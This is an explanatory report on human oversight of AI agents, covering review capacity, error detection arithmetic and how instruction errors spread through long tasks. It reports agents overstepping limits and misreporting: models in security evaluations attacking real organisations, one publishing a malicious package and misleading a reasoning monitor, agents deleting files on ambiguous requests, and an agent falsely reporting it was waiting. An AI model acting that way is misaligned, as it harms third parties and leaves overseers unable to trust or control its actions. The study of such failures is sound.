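# Human oversight capacity and the spread of errors in AI-assisted work

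## What does it mean to oversee AI-assisted work?

Human oversight of AI-assisted work is the checking and steering that people do when an AI system carries out a task for them, such as writing software, booking tickets or compiling business reports. A person writes an instruction, and the AI system works through it in many steps, sometimes for hours. Someone, often the person who wrote the instruction, then has to make sure the result is right before anyone relies on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines oversight broadly, as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. It also describes how these systems generate actions and output faster than their users can meaningfully review them. Some of the work therefore goes out unread, and people miss errors in some of the work they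 do read.

### Agents and tool calls

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a file system or a database. Definitions differ on borderline cases. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) also requires the system to plan for itself, which excludes a program that only completes the line of code a developer is typing.

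An agent is built around a language model, which cannot open a file or send an email by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model can write a structured request, called a *tool call*, that names a tool and fills in the details, such as a database lookup with a customer's number. Other software runs the lookup and returns the result to the model, which writes either another tool call or a final answer. A long task repeats this loop many times, and later turns depend on the results of earlier ones. Because the model never runs anything itself, the software around it can hold a request until a person approves it.

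People who delegate a task to an agent also delegate much of the judgement it requires. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, point out that people delegate in short, under-specified phrases such as "fix a piece of code". The agent has to interpret the phrase, plan the work, choose its actions and decide what to report at the end, and it can depart from the person's wishes at any of these stages. A faulty final report is especially awkward because it may be the first thing a supervisor reads. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who thought the failures they rated as more severe were harder to notice.

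### Checking before, during and after the work

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 software developers in the summer of 2025 about how they oversee AI agents. Before the work started, developers wrote standing instructions and lists of things the agent must never delete, or they drafted a plan with the agent and corrected it. While the agent worked, they could read its log and stop it, but they rarely did. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had already split their tasks into small pieces that an agent finished quickly. The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, which meant reading the changes, running tests and sending the agent back to fix things. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after a task, so the division into stages partly reflects their questions.

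The same options exist outside software development. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. A user buying museum tickets can edit the agent's plan so that it uses the museum's own website, take over the browser if the agent gets stuck, approve the payment, and read a summary at the end.

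The request for a yes before payment is an *approval prompt*, in which an agent asks a person to allow one action before taking it. A prompt gives the person control only if it comes in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, observes that asking after an irreversible action only notifies the person. People can also consider only so many prompts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approval of every action as impossible once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends human decisions at selected points instead.

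Practice has moved the same way. In early 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked its user by default to approve each action. Anthropic still offers this as Manual mode, which stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, but new interactive sessions now normally start in a mode where a second AI model reviews the actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), part of the reason is that users approved 97% of the prompts, though they rejected 39% of the plans. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, but it is consistent with *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention after many mostly harmless approval prompts.

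Reviewing finished work spares the supervisor these interruptions, but it happens after the agent has acted, and its quality depends on what the reviewer can compare the work with. A developer can check software by running its tests, but a reviewer checking a report on a customer's account has to go back to the invoices. Software also dominates the evidence, accounting for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample of traffic from its customers' systems, far more than any other field. Findings about reviewing code may not hold for work that has no tests.

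People had trouble supervising machines long before there were agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial plants and flight decks, where designers automated what they could and left the operator to watch a system that usually worked and take over when it failed. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An operator who only watches also loses the skills needed to take over, and a takeover tends to come when something unusual has gone wrong. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" where designers had brought in the computer because human judgement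 was inadequate. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to agents. It fits someone watching an agent's log better than someone reviewing finished work, because a report does not change while someone reads it, but a reviewer who finds nothing wrong day after day faces a similar demand on their attention.

### Instruction errors and execution errors

An *instruction error* is a wrong fact, missing detail, ambiguity or contradiction in the person's request. An *execution error* is a mistake the agent makes while carrying out an adequate request. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed agent runs, similarly has separate categories for requests that lacked necessary information and for agents that failed to follow an instruction or a plan.

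Execution errors can be mundane. One participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used Magentic-UI to put a pizza, garlic puffs and fries in an online shopping cart. The agent's log listed all three items, but the cart held only two, and the participant believed the log. In coding, *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs and found that the most common trigger was a false premise, accounting for 30.7% of the decisive errors. In these cases, the agent assumed something untrue about its task or surroundings and reasoned consistently from there. In one run, the agent concluded, without checking, that it lacked permission for an operation.

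Whether an error lies in the agent's work or in the request depends on what counts as an adequate instruction. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about writing "do this in Python" even where Python seemed the only sensible reading. A colleague would have inferred it, but an agent might not. A workable test is to attribute the error to the agent if the instruction, read together with the material the agent had, settled the point, and to the request otherwise. The two are easy to confuse from the outside. Anthropic's analysis of why people interrupt Claude Code puts "missing technical context or corrections" into a single category, the largest at 32%, which mixes people repairing their own requests with people repairing the agent's work.

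How an error is distributed matters as much as its source. Suppose an agent writes a report on each of a company's customers, and its instructions mistakenly give last year's interest rate for overdue bills. Every report that includes interest will be wrong in the same way. If the agent instead counts one customer's invoice twice, only that customer's report will be wrong. The first kind of error *recurs* across items, while errors of the second kind are *scattered* among them. Instruction errors often recur and execution errors are often scattered, but there are exceptions. An instruction may be ambiguous only for the three customers who pay in a foreign currency, and an agent may write a faulty program for adding up invoices and use it for every customer.

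### Coverage, detection and what escapes

In a proper check, a qualified person takes the time to compare an item with its sources. *Coverage* is the share of items that receive a proper check, not just a glance. The *detection rate* is the chance that a check finds an error present in the item. An *escaped error* is one that is still in the work when someone relies on it. An error can escape because nobody checked the item or because the checker missed it.

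Financial auditors have long separated these two routes. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets US standards for auditing public companies, distinguishes in *AS 2315* between sampling risk and nonsampling risk. Sampling risk comes from examining only some of the items, which may differ from the rest. Nonsampling risk remains even if the auditor examines everything, because the auditor may fail to recognise a misstatement or may use a procedure that cannot reveal it. In the PCAOB's example, asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's books will not reveal debts that the company never recorded. Similarly, when the agent Magentic-UI was asked for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, in most of the failed attempts it never scrolled to the section with the appetizers. A reviewer could have checked every recipe on its list and found nothing wrong with any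 of them. A single detection rate therefore averages over kinds of error, and for some kinds the rate may be close to zero.

Suppose the agent with the customer reports prepares 60 a day, and 5% are wrong, with the errors scattered among the reports. A proper check takes 15 minutes and finds 60% of the errors. One supervisor has 360 minutes a day for checking and picks reports at random.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
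|---|---|---|
| Review load (time needed to check everything) | 60 × 15 minutes | 900 minutes |
| Review capacity (time available for proper checks) | given | 360 minutes |
| Reports checked | 360 ÷ 15 | 24 |
| Coverage | 24 ÷ 60 | 40% |
| Wrong reports per day | 60 × 0.05 | 3 |
| Wrong reports caught | 3 × 0.40 × 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Wrong reports that escape | 3 − 0.72 | 2.28 |

In general, the number of escaped errors is

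items × error rate × (1 − coverage × detection rate).

Coverage times detection rate is 0.24, so the supervisor has roughly a one-in-four chance of both opening a wrong report and seeing what is wrong. On an average day, 2.28 errors escape, 1.8 of them in reports the supervisor never opened and 0.48 in reports the supervisor checked and passed. A supervisor with perfect detection would still miss the 1.8, while one who had time to check all 60 reports at the same detection rate would miss 1.2.

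The detection rate is the only input based on research, and that research is old. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports that programmers who reviewed each other's work caught between 31% and 93% of the defects, with a median of around 60%. In the formula, a detection rate of 31% gives 2.63 escaped errors a day, and 93% gives 1.88. Those reviewers were reading code, much of it written by people they could ask, so the figure is a stand-in for the detection rate in reports written by an agent. The other inputs are assumed round numbers. An error rate of 5% is not obviously pessimistic, since the same paper cites defect rates of 21 to 26% in spreadsheets that people had made and were using at work.

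The calculation leaves out the time it takes to correct a report and assumes that the supervisor never marks a good report as wrong. It also uses averages, which don't show what the supervisor experiences from day to day. If errors in different reports are independent, then on about 48% of days the supervisor will read 24 reports and find no errors. An average of about 2.3 wrong reports still go out on those days, nearly the same as on other days.

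Recurring errors behave differently. Suppose the outdated interest rate is in all 60 reports. The checks are not independent, because they all depend on whether the supervisor knows the current rate. A supervisor who knows it will probably notice the error in the first report or two, but one who wrote the old rate into the instruction, and still believes it, will pass all 24 reports they check, and 60 wrong reports will go out that day. If each check had an independent 60% chance of exposing the error, the chance of missing it five times in a row would be about 1%, and the supervisor would almost certainly find it before mid-morning.

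## How does a mistaken instruction become wrong work?

The outdated interest rate makes 60 customer reports wrong because the agent uses the figure without questioning it. An agent that receives a faulty instruction could instead object, ask a question, or proceed and state its assumption. Agents often choose an interpretation and continue without telling the supervisor, who then has nothing to respond to. The usual checks on finished work are poor at detecting this.

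### Four kinds of instruction error

The old interest rate is a *wrong premise*, something untrue that the request rests on. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. A program stops because it cannot find a package (a bundle of ready-made code), and the user asks an agent to reinstall it. The package is already on the computer, but the program is running in a different software environment. An agent that obeys will reinstall the package, and the program will fail again. To help, the agent has to doubt the user's diagnosis and check which environment is active.

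Other requests are accurate but have a *missing detail*. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) deletes the mention of ascending order from a task that asks for a grid of numbers to be sorted in ascending order by the sums of its rows. The shorter version still reads like a complete request, so an agent has no obvious reason to stop. Ascending order is a fair guess here, but it would be a worse one for a list of unpaid bills, since the person may well want the largest debts at the top.

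*Ambiguity* means that the words fit more than one intention. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) describes a request for pagination. The developer wanted separate pages to click through, but the agent built a page that keeps loading items as the reader scrolls. Anyone who opens the page will see that mistake. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines et al., 2025) reports a worse one. In its test, agents were asked to run the script that tidies up a folder, but the folder contained two scripts. Agents often guessed from the file names, ran one script without opening it, and deleted all the files.

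The same researchers asked agents to protect confidential files by giving everyone full permission to read, change and run them. This is a *contradiction*, because the method defeats the aim however the request is read. The agents should have objected, but they often just changed the permissions.

Ruan and colleagues also looked at how agents respond to faulty instructions in real use. Software engineers read 100 randomly chosen coding sessions, all longer than eight turns, and judged that 47 began with an instruction that was incomplete, incorrect or both. Following the instruction to the letter would not have finished the job in any of the 47, but the agents did so anyway in 22. In nine they found the real problem and acted on it. In the other 16 they asked a question but stayed within the user's mistaken framing, like an agent asking which version of the package to reinstall.

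The engineers had no category for an agent that proceeds and states its assumption, so the study does not show how often that happens. The 47% figure is probably too high for coding in general, because sessions that start badly tend to run longer and the sample left out short ones.

### Experiments with damaged instructions

Experiments can show what an agent would have done with a better instruction, which real sessions rarely do. Researchers take programming tasks that have a good description and a set of tests, damage the description, leave the tests alone, and count how many of the resulting programs still pass.

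*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) tested flawed instructions using HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. The language model GPT-4 made each task description incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and five researchers checked the changes. On HumanEval, GPT-4 solved 73.8% of the original tasks, 45.1% of the incomplete ones, 34.8% of the ambiguous ones and 6.7% of the contradictory ones. Nearly all the programs still ran. With contradictory descriptions, 89% ran but gave wrong results, up from 24% with the originals. A user who checked only that the programs ran would have missed most of these errors.

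One task was to compute the volume of a triangular prism. When the description no longer mentioned that the prism was triangular, the model wrote a function that required the user to supply the area of the base. When the prism was described as a three-sided form stretched across a distance, the model computed the area of a triangle and left out the distance. A contradictory version of the description asked for both code and a textual formula, and the model returned both.

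The 6.7% needs careful interpretation because the tests still checked for the original behaviour, so a model given conflicting demands could pass only by guessing which one the researchers had added. The low score shows that contradictory instructions led to unwanted programs, but not that a better programmer would have passed. A good programmer would have asked which demand to drop, and asking earned no credit. In a separate exercise, Larbi and colleagues asked seven models to tell clear descriptions from damaged ones. The best scored below 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

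Akli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with milder damage and ten models. They produced 6,573 damaged descriptions by removing one constraint, replacing precise words with vague ones, or adding typing and formatting errors. They also added LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems with long descriptions. The table shows the best and worst results among the ten models, measured as the percentage-point change in the share of tasks solved.

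| Damage | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint removed | −7.9 to −15.3 | −5.1 to −10.8 | +1.2 to −4.0 |
| Precise words made vague | −1.3 to −12.2 | −1.5 to −3.2 | +1.7 to −1.5 |
| Typing and formatting errors | +1.8 to −3.7 | +0.5 to −1.6 | +0.8 to −1.5 |

Typing mistakes, which a reader would notice first, did almost no harm. Removing a constraint did the most harm, and it leaves no trace in the text. A small model that the researchers trained to sort descriptions by type of damage mainly confused descriptions that lacked a constraint with intact ones. It also flagged 33 of the original MBPP descriptions, which people had written as test questions, and three researchers agreed that 24 of them lacked something necessary.

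The researchers attribute the small losses on LiveCodeBench to its worked examples. If a description includes sample inputs with their correct outputs, a model can often recover a missing rule from them. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because HumanEval tasks typically have examples too. Several of the models also solved fewer than a quarter of the LiveCodeBench tasks to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

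The smaller losses in 2026 come at least partly from milder damage to the descriptions, rather than from better models. DeepSeek-Coder-33B was tested in both studies, and on HumanEval it lost 22.5 points from incomplete descriptions in the first and 10.4 in the second. The strongest models in the 2026 study, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, each lost 9.7 points on HumanEval when one constraint was missing. Both models date from 2025, and current models may do better.

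### False beliefs and blind pursuit

BASIS covers users who are simply wrong about their situation, which neither of the other studies did. Its 390 scenarios are about programming, education, personal preferences and cultural matters such as cooking. In one, a home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. One model suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to hold the mixture together. GPT-5 corrected the cook's assumption and described a better way to prepare the paste.

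Ruan and colleagues used language models to write the scenarios and to grade the answers. Each answer's score was the share of checklist items it met. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 24% when asked only for a solution, and 37% when told to work out what the user believed and use that in its answer. Telling it to reason step by step gave only 26%, so longer thinking alone does not explain the gain. However, the instruction to consider the user's beliefs may also have hinted that something was wrong with them. Adding ten turns of earlier conversation raised the score to 68%. Much of the low starting score is therefore probably due to missing evidence, since a single message often doesn't contain enough information to show that the user is mistaken.

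An agent that acts on a computer can do more damage than one that gives advice. Shayegani and colleagues tested agents that operate a whole desktop, which is closer to office work than short programming tasks are. Of their 90 tasks, 30 were ambiguous or lacked details, 30 were contradictory or impossible, and 30 looked harmless but led the agent to something that should have stopped it, such as a threat in a text file it was supposed to post as a comment. On average, nine models from 2024 and 2025 set out to do the undesirable thing in 80.8% of the tasks and completed it in 41.3%. The researchers call this tendency *blind goal-directedness*. Claude Opus 4, the least prone to it, still showed it in 63.3% of the tasks.

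On the ambiguous tasks, agents showed the behaviour in 74.0% of cases and carried it through in 42.6%. On the contradictory and impossible tasks, they showed it in 87.4% and carried it through in 28.9%. The completion rate was lower partly because nearly half of those tasks could not succeed. Failed attempts could still do harm. One task called for a disk partition of 20,000 gigabytes, which was impossible on the test computer. Agents that failed to create it in the graphical interface turned to low-level commands and sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start.

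These percentages suggest that agents in 2025 tended to proceed when an instruction was bad. They do not estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers had refined the tasks until they reliably brought out the behaviour. Some agents justified an action only by saying that the user had asked for it.

### Why ordinary checks miss these errors

If the work and whatever a reviewer compares it with both come from the same faulty instruction, they will match. *The Specification Paradox* (Sirqueira and Faciroli, 2026) describes how an AI system can carry one reading of an unclear software requirement into the code, the tests and the documentation at once. If that reading is wrong, all three are wrong, but the tests still pass and the documentation still describes the code accurately. The paper uses the term *specification overfitting* for a program that fits its written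 specification but fails to solve the underlying problem.

The same thing could happen with the customer reports. Suppose the agent adds a table of all the interest owed and an automatic test that recalculates every charge. If they all used last year's rate, the figures would agree to the last cent.

Sirqueira and Faciroli argue that the better AI systems become at producing software, the more the result depends on people specifying it correctly. This is the paradox in their article's title, and they report no experiment of their own to test it. Their view may be too pessimistic, because a more capable system can also be better at noticing that the specification is wrong. In BASIS, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37% when told to consider the user's beliefs, compared with 11% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, an older and smaller model.

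There is some direct evidence that people's own tests can mislead them about whether their code works. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) gave 72 people with training in software requirements a short Python task, such as suggesting free times for a meeting. The task description left several rules unstated. Participants worked with ChatGPT-4o, wrote at least five tests of their own, and confirmed that their code passed them. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on the code. Code from participants who had written no specification failed an average of 21.54 of the 33 tests, and these participants had overestimated their pass rate by about 23 percentage points.

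A second group began by filling in a light template for the goal, inputs, outputs and constraints. Its code did little better, failing 19.67 tests. A third group used a longer template, with sections for what must always hold, what must never happen, and how to treat unusual cases and ties. Its code failed 11.38 tests, and its members *underestimated* their pass rate by about 22 points. In writing out the rules, they seem to have seen how much could go wrong.

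The advantage of the long template is less certain than these averages suggest. It was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted their model of the failure counts and corrected for multiple comparisons. The hidden tests also covered mostly the same categories as the long template, and were partly based on rules that the researchers considered plausible. Still, only one of the 72 programs passed all the hidden tests, although every program had passed its participant's own tests.

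A supervisor who wrote the mistake brings the same belief to the review. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the supervisor still believes in the old interest rate, and that someone who knows the right rate notices the error in 60% of checks. The chance of missing it in five reports is then

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 51%,

compared with about 1% for someone who is certain to know the right rate. Reading all 60 reports would only bring it down to 50%. A colleague with a 10% chance of sharing the belief would miss the error about 11% of the time after just five reports. The inputs are invented, but whatever their values, extra checks by one person cannot push the chance of a miss below the chance that this person shares the mistake. Comparing one report with the signed contract would do more good than reading another 50 against the instruction.

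### A wrong premise in security tests

In 2026, a false premise in Anthropic's instructions contributed to attacks on real organisations. The company tests how well its Claude models can break into computer systems by having them retrieve hidden information from a target machine. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four incidents, the models broke into outside organisations' systems.

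Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes the human mistakes behind the first three incidents. Anthropic and the partner that ran the test environment had misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the connection was open. Checking the connections more carefully before the tests, or monitoring the logs during them, could have revealed the mistake. The instructions contained a wrong premise and also set no limits on where a model could look for the hidden information. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company.

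In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had arguably been reasonable to treat what they found as part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and also found two faults in the models. They had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they had been reckless, continuing the task even when this could cause harm.

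The company was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran the model from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests that the false premise and the reasoning the model had built on it affected how it interpreted everything that followed. A monitoring system that reads the model's reasoning would also have missed the incident, because that reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated.

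Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that it had permission to attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearly stating what was off limits would probably have helped.

Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The models also ran without the safeguards on its released products. The slow discovery is easier to imagine happening in other settings. Anthropic found the first three incidents within about a day of starting to search its records in July, but the earliest dated from April. Presumably it had not searched sooner because it believed there was no connection to worry about. It found the fourth incident, from January, only after learning in August that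 its first search had missed some records.

### How much wrong work starts with the instruction?

Faulty instructions explain only part of what goes wrong. Tang and colleagues used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and found 16,118. They attributed 15.36% of these episodes to an underspecified instruction and 36.49% to the agent's failure to follow a clear one. They could not determine the cause of 26.85%. Underspecified instructions mattered more when the agent misread the developer's intention, which happened in 26.95% of all episodes. Of those misreadings, 44.10% involved an underspecified instruction.

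The cause labels are rough, since the model that assigned them agreed with human experts only 72% of the time. The study also counts only the faults that developers noticed and mentioned. Developers don't complain about a wrong premise they still believe, so the study probably undercounts instruction errors, especially wrong premises. This may help explain why Ruan and colleagues found faulty instructions in as many as 47% of their sessions, since their engineers looked for problems that the developer might never have seen.

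Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, examined the factual claims that AI agents write down while they reason. They extracted 76,537 claims from 400 runs by four models on realistic software tasks, and had another AI system check each one against the task description, the code and the documentation. Of the claims about what the task required, 5.5% were wrong, compared with 13.5% of claims about how the existing code worked and 14.7% of claims about what a proposed fix would achieve. The researchers traced 127 of the 188 failed solutions to at least one faulty claim.

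The agents in this study misread the task less often than they misread the code, and when they did misread the task, they mostly applied a rule to too many cases or too few. But the task descriptions spelled out the required behaviour in detail, so the 5.5% measures how well agents read good instructions and is weak evidence of how they cope with bad ones. A manager's two-line request for a market report gives an agent far less to go on, and may well cause a larger share of the errors.

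## How does an early error spread through later work?

Long tasks go wrong more often than short ones for two reasons. An agent that takes more steps has more chances to make a mistake, and a mistake can spoil later steps that use its result. Simple arithmetic is enough to calculate the effect of the extra chances, but measuring how far mistakes spread takes experiments. Most of those so far are about software.

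### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has 20 steps and the agent fails each one 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a run is free of error is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

With 100 steps, about 0.6% of runs would be free of error. For 90% of the 20-step runs to be free of error, the agent could fail only about 0.5% of the steps, so it would have to fail a tenth as often.

It is reasonable to assume that the 60 customer reports are independent, because no report uses another. In many tasks, though, each step depends on the one before. An agent might collect sales figures, build a spreadsheet from them, and write a recommendation based on the spreadsheet. A wrong sales figure can then affect the recommendation.

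This dependence leaves the 36% unchanged, because it only matters once something has gone wrong. What changes is how much of the work is wrong. On average, 12.83 of the 20 steps come before the first error or contain it, and 7.17 come after it. If *q* is the chance that a step fails after an earlier error, the average number of wrong steps is

12.83 × 0.05 + 7.17 × *q*.

| Chance that a step fails after an earlier error | Average number of wrong steps out of 20 |
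|---|---|
| 5% (errors do not spread) | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.4 |
| 100% (every later step inherits the error) | 7.8 |

The share of clean runs is 36% in every row, so it can't show whether errors are spreading. To find out, researchers have to compare steps that build on faulty work with steps that build on sound work.

### Requests that build on one another

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) made this comparison with a test called BOBA-Bench. They reconstructed its 280 chains of 20 programming requests from the histories of 140 open-source projects. The agent receives one request at a time and continues from the program it produced for the previous one. Each request starts a new conversation, so the agent remembers nothing of its earlier work. Hidden tests check the program after every request, but the agent never learns the results.

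Ten models from 2026 attempted every chain eight times. A chain counted as complete if the final program passed all the tests. The models completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67%, and the weakest, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 39%.

Most of the drop from 95% to 51% comes from multiplying the per-request success rate across a chain. At 95% per request, about 36% of chains should finish without a failure, and just under 40% did. The 51% also includes chains in which the agent made a mistake and fixed it before the end. The drop would look much the same if errors did not spread at all.

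Better evidence comes from sorting the requests by how many earlier ones were still failing when the agent started.

| Earlier requests still failing | Success on the next request, average of ten models | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5% | 90.7–96.5% |
| 1 | 88.3% | 84.2–93.6% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 75.9–91.9% |
| 3 or more | 73.6% | 61.1–82.9% |

After one unresolved failure, the chance that the next request fails rises from 6.5% to 11.7%. Difficult requests tend to occur in the same projects, so some of these agents may have been struggling with a hard project rather than with their own mistakes. To separate the two, Cuadron and Gupta took points where an agent had just submitted faulty work and gave the same model the same next request on the developers' own correct code. GPT-6 Astra failed 28.5% of these requests on its own faulty code and 13.5% on the developers' code. Kimi K3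 failed 25.0% and 5.6%. Claude Fable 5 failed 21.8% and 13.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. Hard requests therefore explain part of the rise in failures for some models, but faulty earlier work also makes later failures more likely.

Models worked about equally well with earlier code written by agents or by developers, as long as it was correct. When the agent's work on every previous request had passed its tests, eleven models scored between 3.6 percentage points lower and 0.8 points higher on agent-written code than on the developers' code. This comparison could only include stages of a project that an agent had reached with all its earlier work verified, so it may leave out the hardest projects.

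The agents rarely fixed what they had broken. Depending on the model, only 14 to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, mostly within the next one or two requests. The agents ran their own tests before 97% of submissions, but passing them was a poor predictor of passing the hidden tests. Among submissions that had just passed the agent's tests, 8.3% failed the hidden ones, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

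Often the agent had damaged its own earlier work. In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to extend a feature it had added at request 8. It searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve, found that the feature was new, and concluded that it could redesign it. Two tests from request 8 then failed. A developer who remembered writing the feature might have been more careful.

All the projects in BOBA-Bench are in Python, and many are small. AI models wrote the requests, and some of the recorded failures are probably unfair to the agents. An AI judge re-examined the most doubtful of 4,787 failures and attributed 795 to the hidden test, usually because the test required more than the request had stated. Each chain has 20 requests, but the longest sequence in which each request uses something from an earlier one typically has about six links. An early error could do more harm in a task where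 every step depends on the one before.

### What one message from outside can do

Cuadron and Gupta also ran the chains with minimal supervision. If any of the chain's tests failed after a request, the agent received a message that verification had failed, without details of what was wrong, and had one attempt at a repair before the next request.

This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-5.6 to 22 for GLM-5.3, and for three of the ten models it could have been due to chance. With the message, agents repaired 28 to 60% of newly failing tests by the end of the next request, compared with 8 to 30% without it.

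A successful repair also seems to stop an error from spreading. In a related experiment with five models, the next request failed 3 to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23 to 31% of the time after an unsuccessful one. Part of that difference may arise because the agents repaired the easier mistakes.

The repairs also raised the share of chains in which the agent broke a previously passing test by 3 to 9 percentage points, because the agent had to fix code it no longer remembered writing. Telling the agent which tests had failed worked much better than repeating the complaint. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 16.8% of its failed requests after one message that didn't name the failing tests, 28.8% after up to four such messages, and 44.5% after a single message that named them.

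The messages in these experiments came from the hidden tests, which detected every failure they were designed to detect. A supervisor who finds 60% of the errors would produce a smaller gain. A real supervisor will also sometimes object to work that is fine, so Cuadron and Gupta measured the harm from these *false alarms* on 100 chains.

| Messages the agent received | GPT-5.6, chains completed | GPT-6 Astra, chains completed |
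|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 49 |
| After every failed request | 60 | 64 |
| Also after 1 in 10 correct requests | 58 | 64 |
| Also after 1 in 2 correct requests | 47 | 53 |

Occasional false alarms did almost no harm. When half of correct requests were rejected, false alarms removed most of the benefit, and the needless repairs used about a third of all calls to the model. In this version of the test, the agent kept the whole chain in one conversation and could see that its earlier work had been sound. False alarms did more harm when each repair began in a new conversation. With one in ten correct requests rejected, a needless repair broke a passing test in 3.5 to 11.4% of cases.

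For software, a supervisor who suspects a mistake should usually say so before asking for the next piece of work. This advice is less certain in other fields. An agent can run tests to check a complaint about a program, but it has no such tests for a market report, so a false complaint can lead it to change a correct conclusion.

### Evidence that agents overlook

Agents often have the information they need to correct a mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs to the fault that caused each failure. The runs came from six systems in which several AI agents work together to answer questions or write programs. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between a fault and its visible result was 67% of the run.

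In 68 of the runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

In 34 runs, the agents noticed a problem and responded, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but none of the responses fully removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

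This also limits what a supervisor can achieve by restoring the agents to an earlier state. Wang and colleagues estimate that returning them to their state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the plan, the task description or a stopping rule was faulty, and the restored agents would have followed it again.

Restoring an agent also does not undo its changes to other systems. In another run the researchers describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would not have restored the account's old name. Where the system allows it, keeping an agent's changes in a separate copy until someone accepts them avoids this problem.

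Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs for this study, and the researchers did not measure how well its labels agree with human annotators' labels. People had previously marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, which allows a partial check. Claude's starting point was within one step of theirs in 59% of cases. The finding about restoring agents is also a judgement from reading the records, since nobody reran the tasks. Every run in the sample failed, so the sample leaves out cases where agents noticed the evidence and recovered.

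*Failure as a Process* covers both failed and successful coding runs, and people made the final decision on every label. In the 1,184 failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7. The median point after which the agent never recovered was step 12, and the first visible sign of failure came at about step 16. Of the successful runs, 71% contained at least one error that the agent corrected.

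Agents reacted to at least one warning sign in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs before the point of no return. This comparison somewhat favors the successful runs, because failed runs typically had only one step between the decisive error and that point. Still, warning signs were about equally common in both groups, so a lack of them does not by itself explain the failures.

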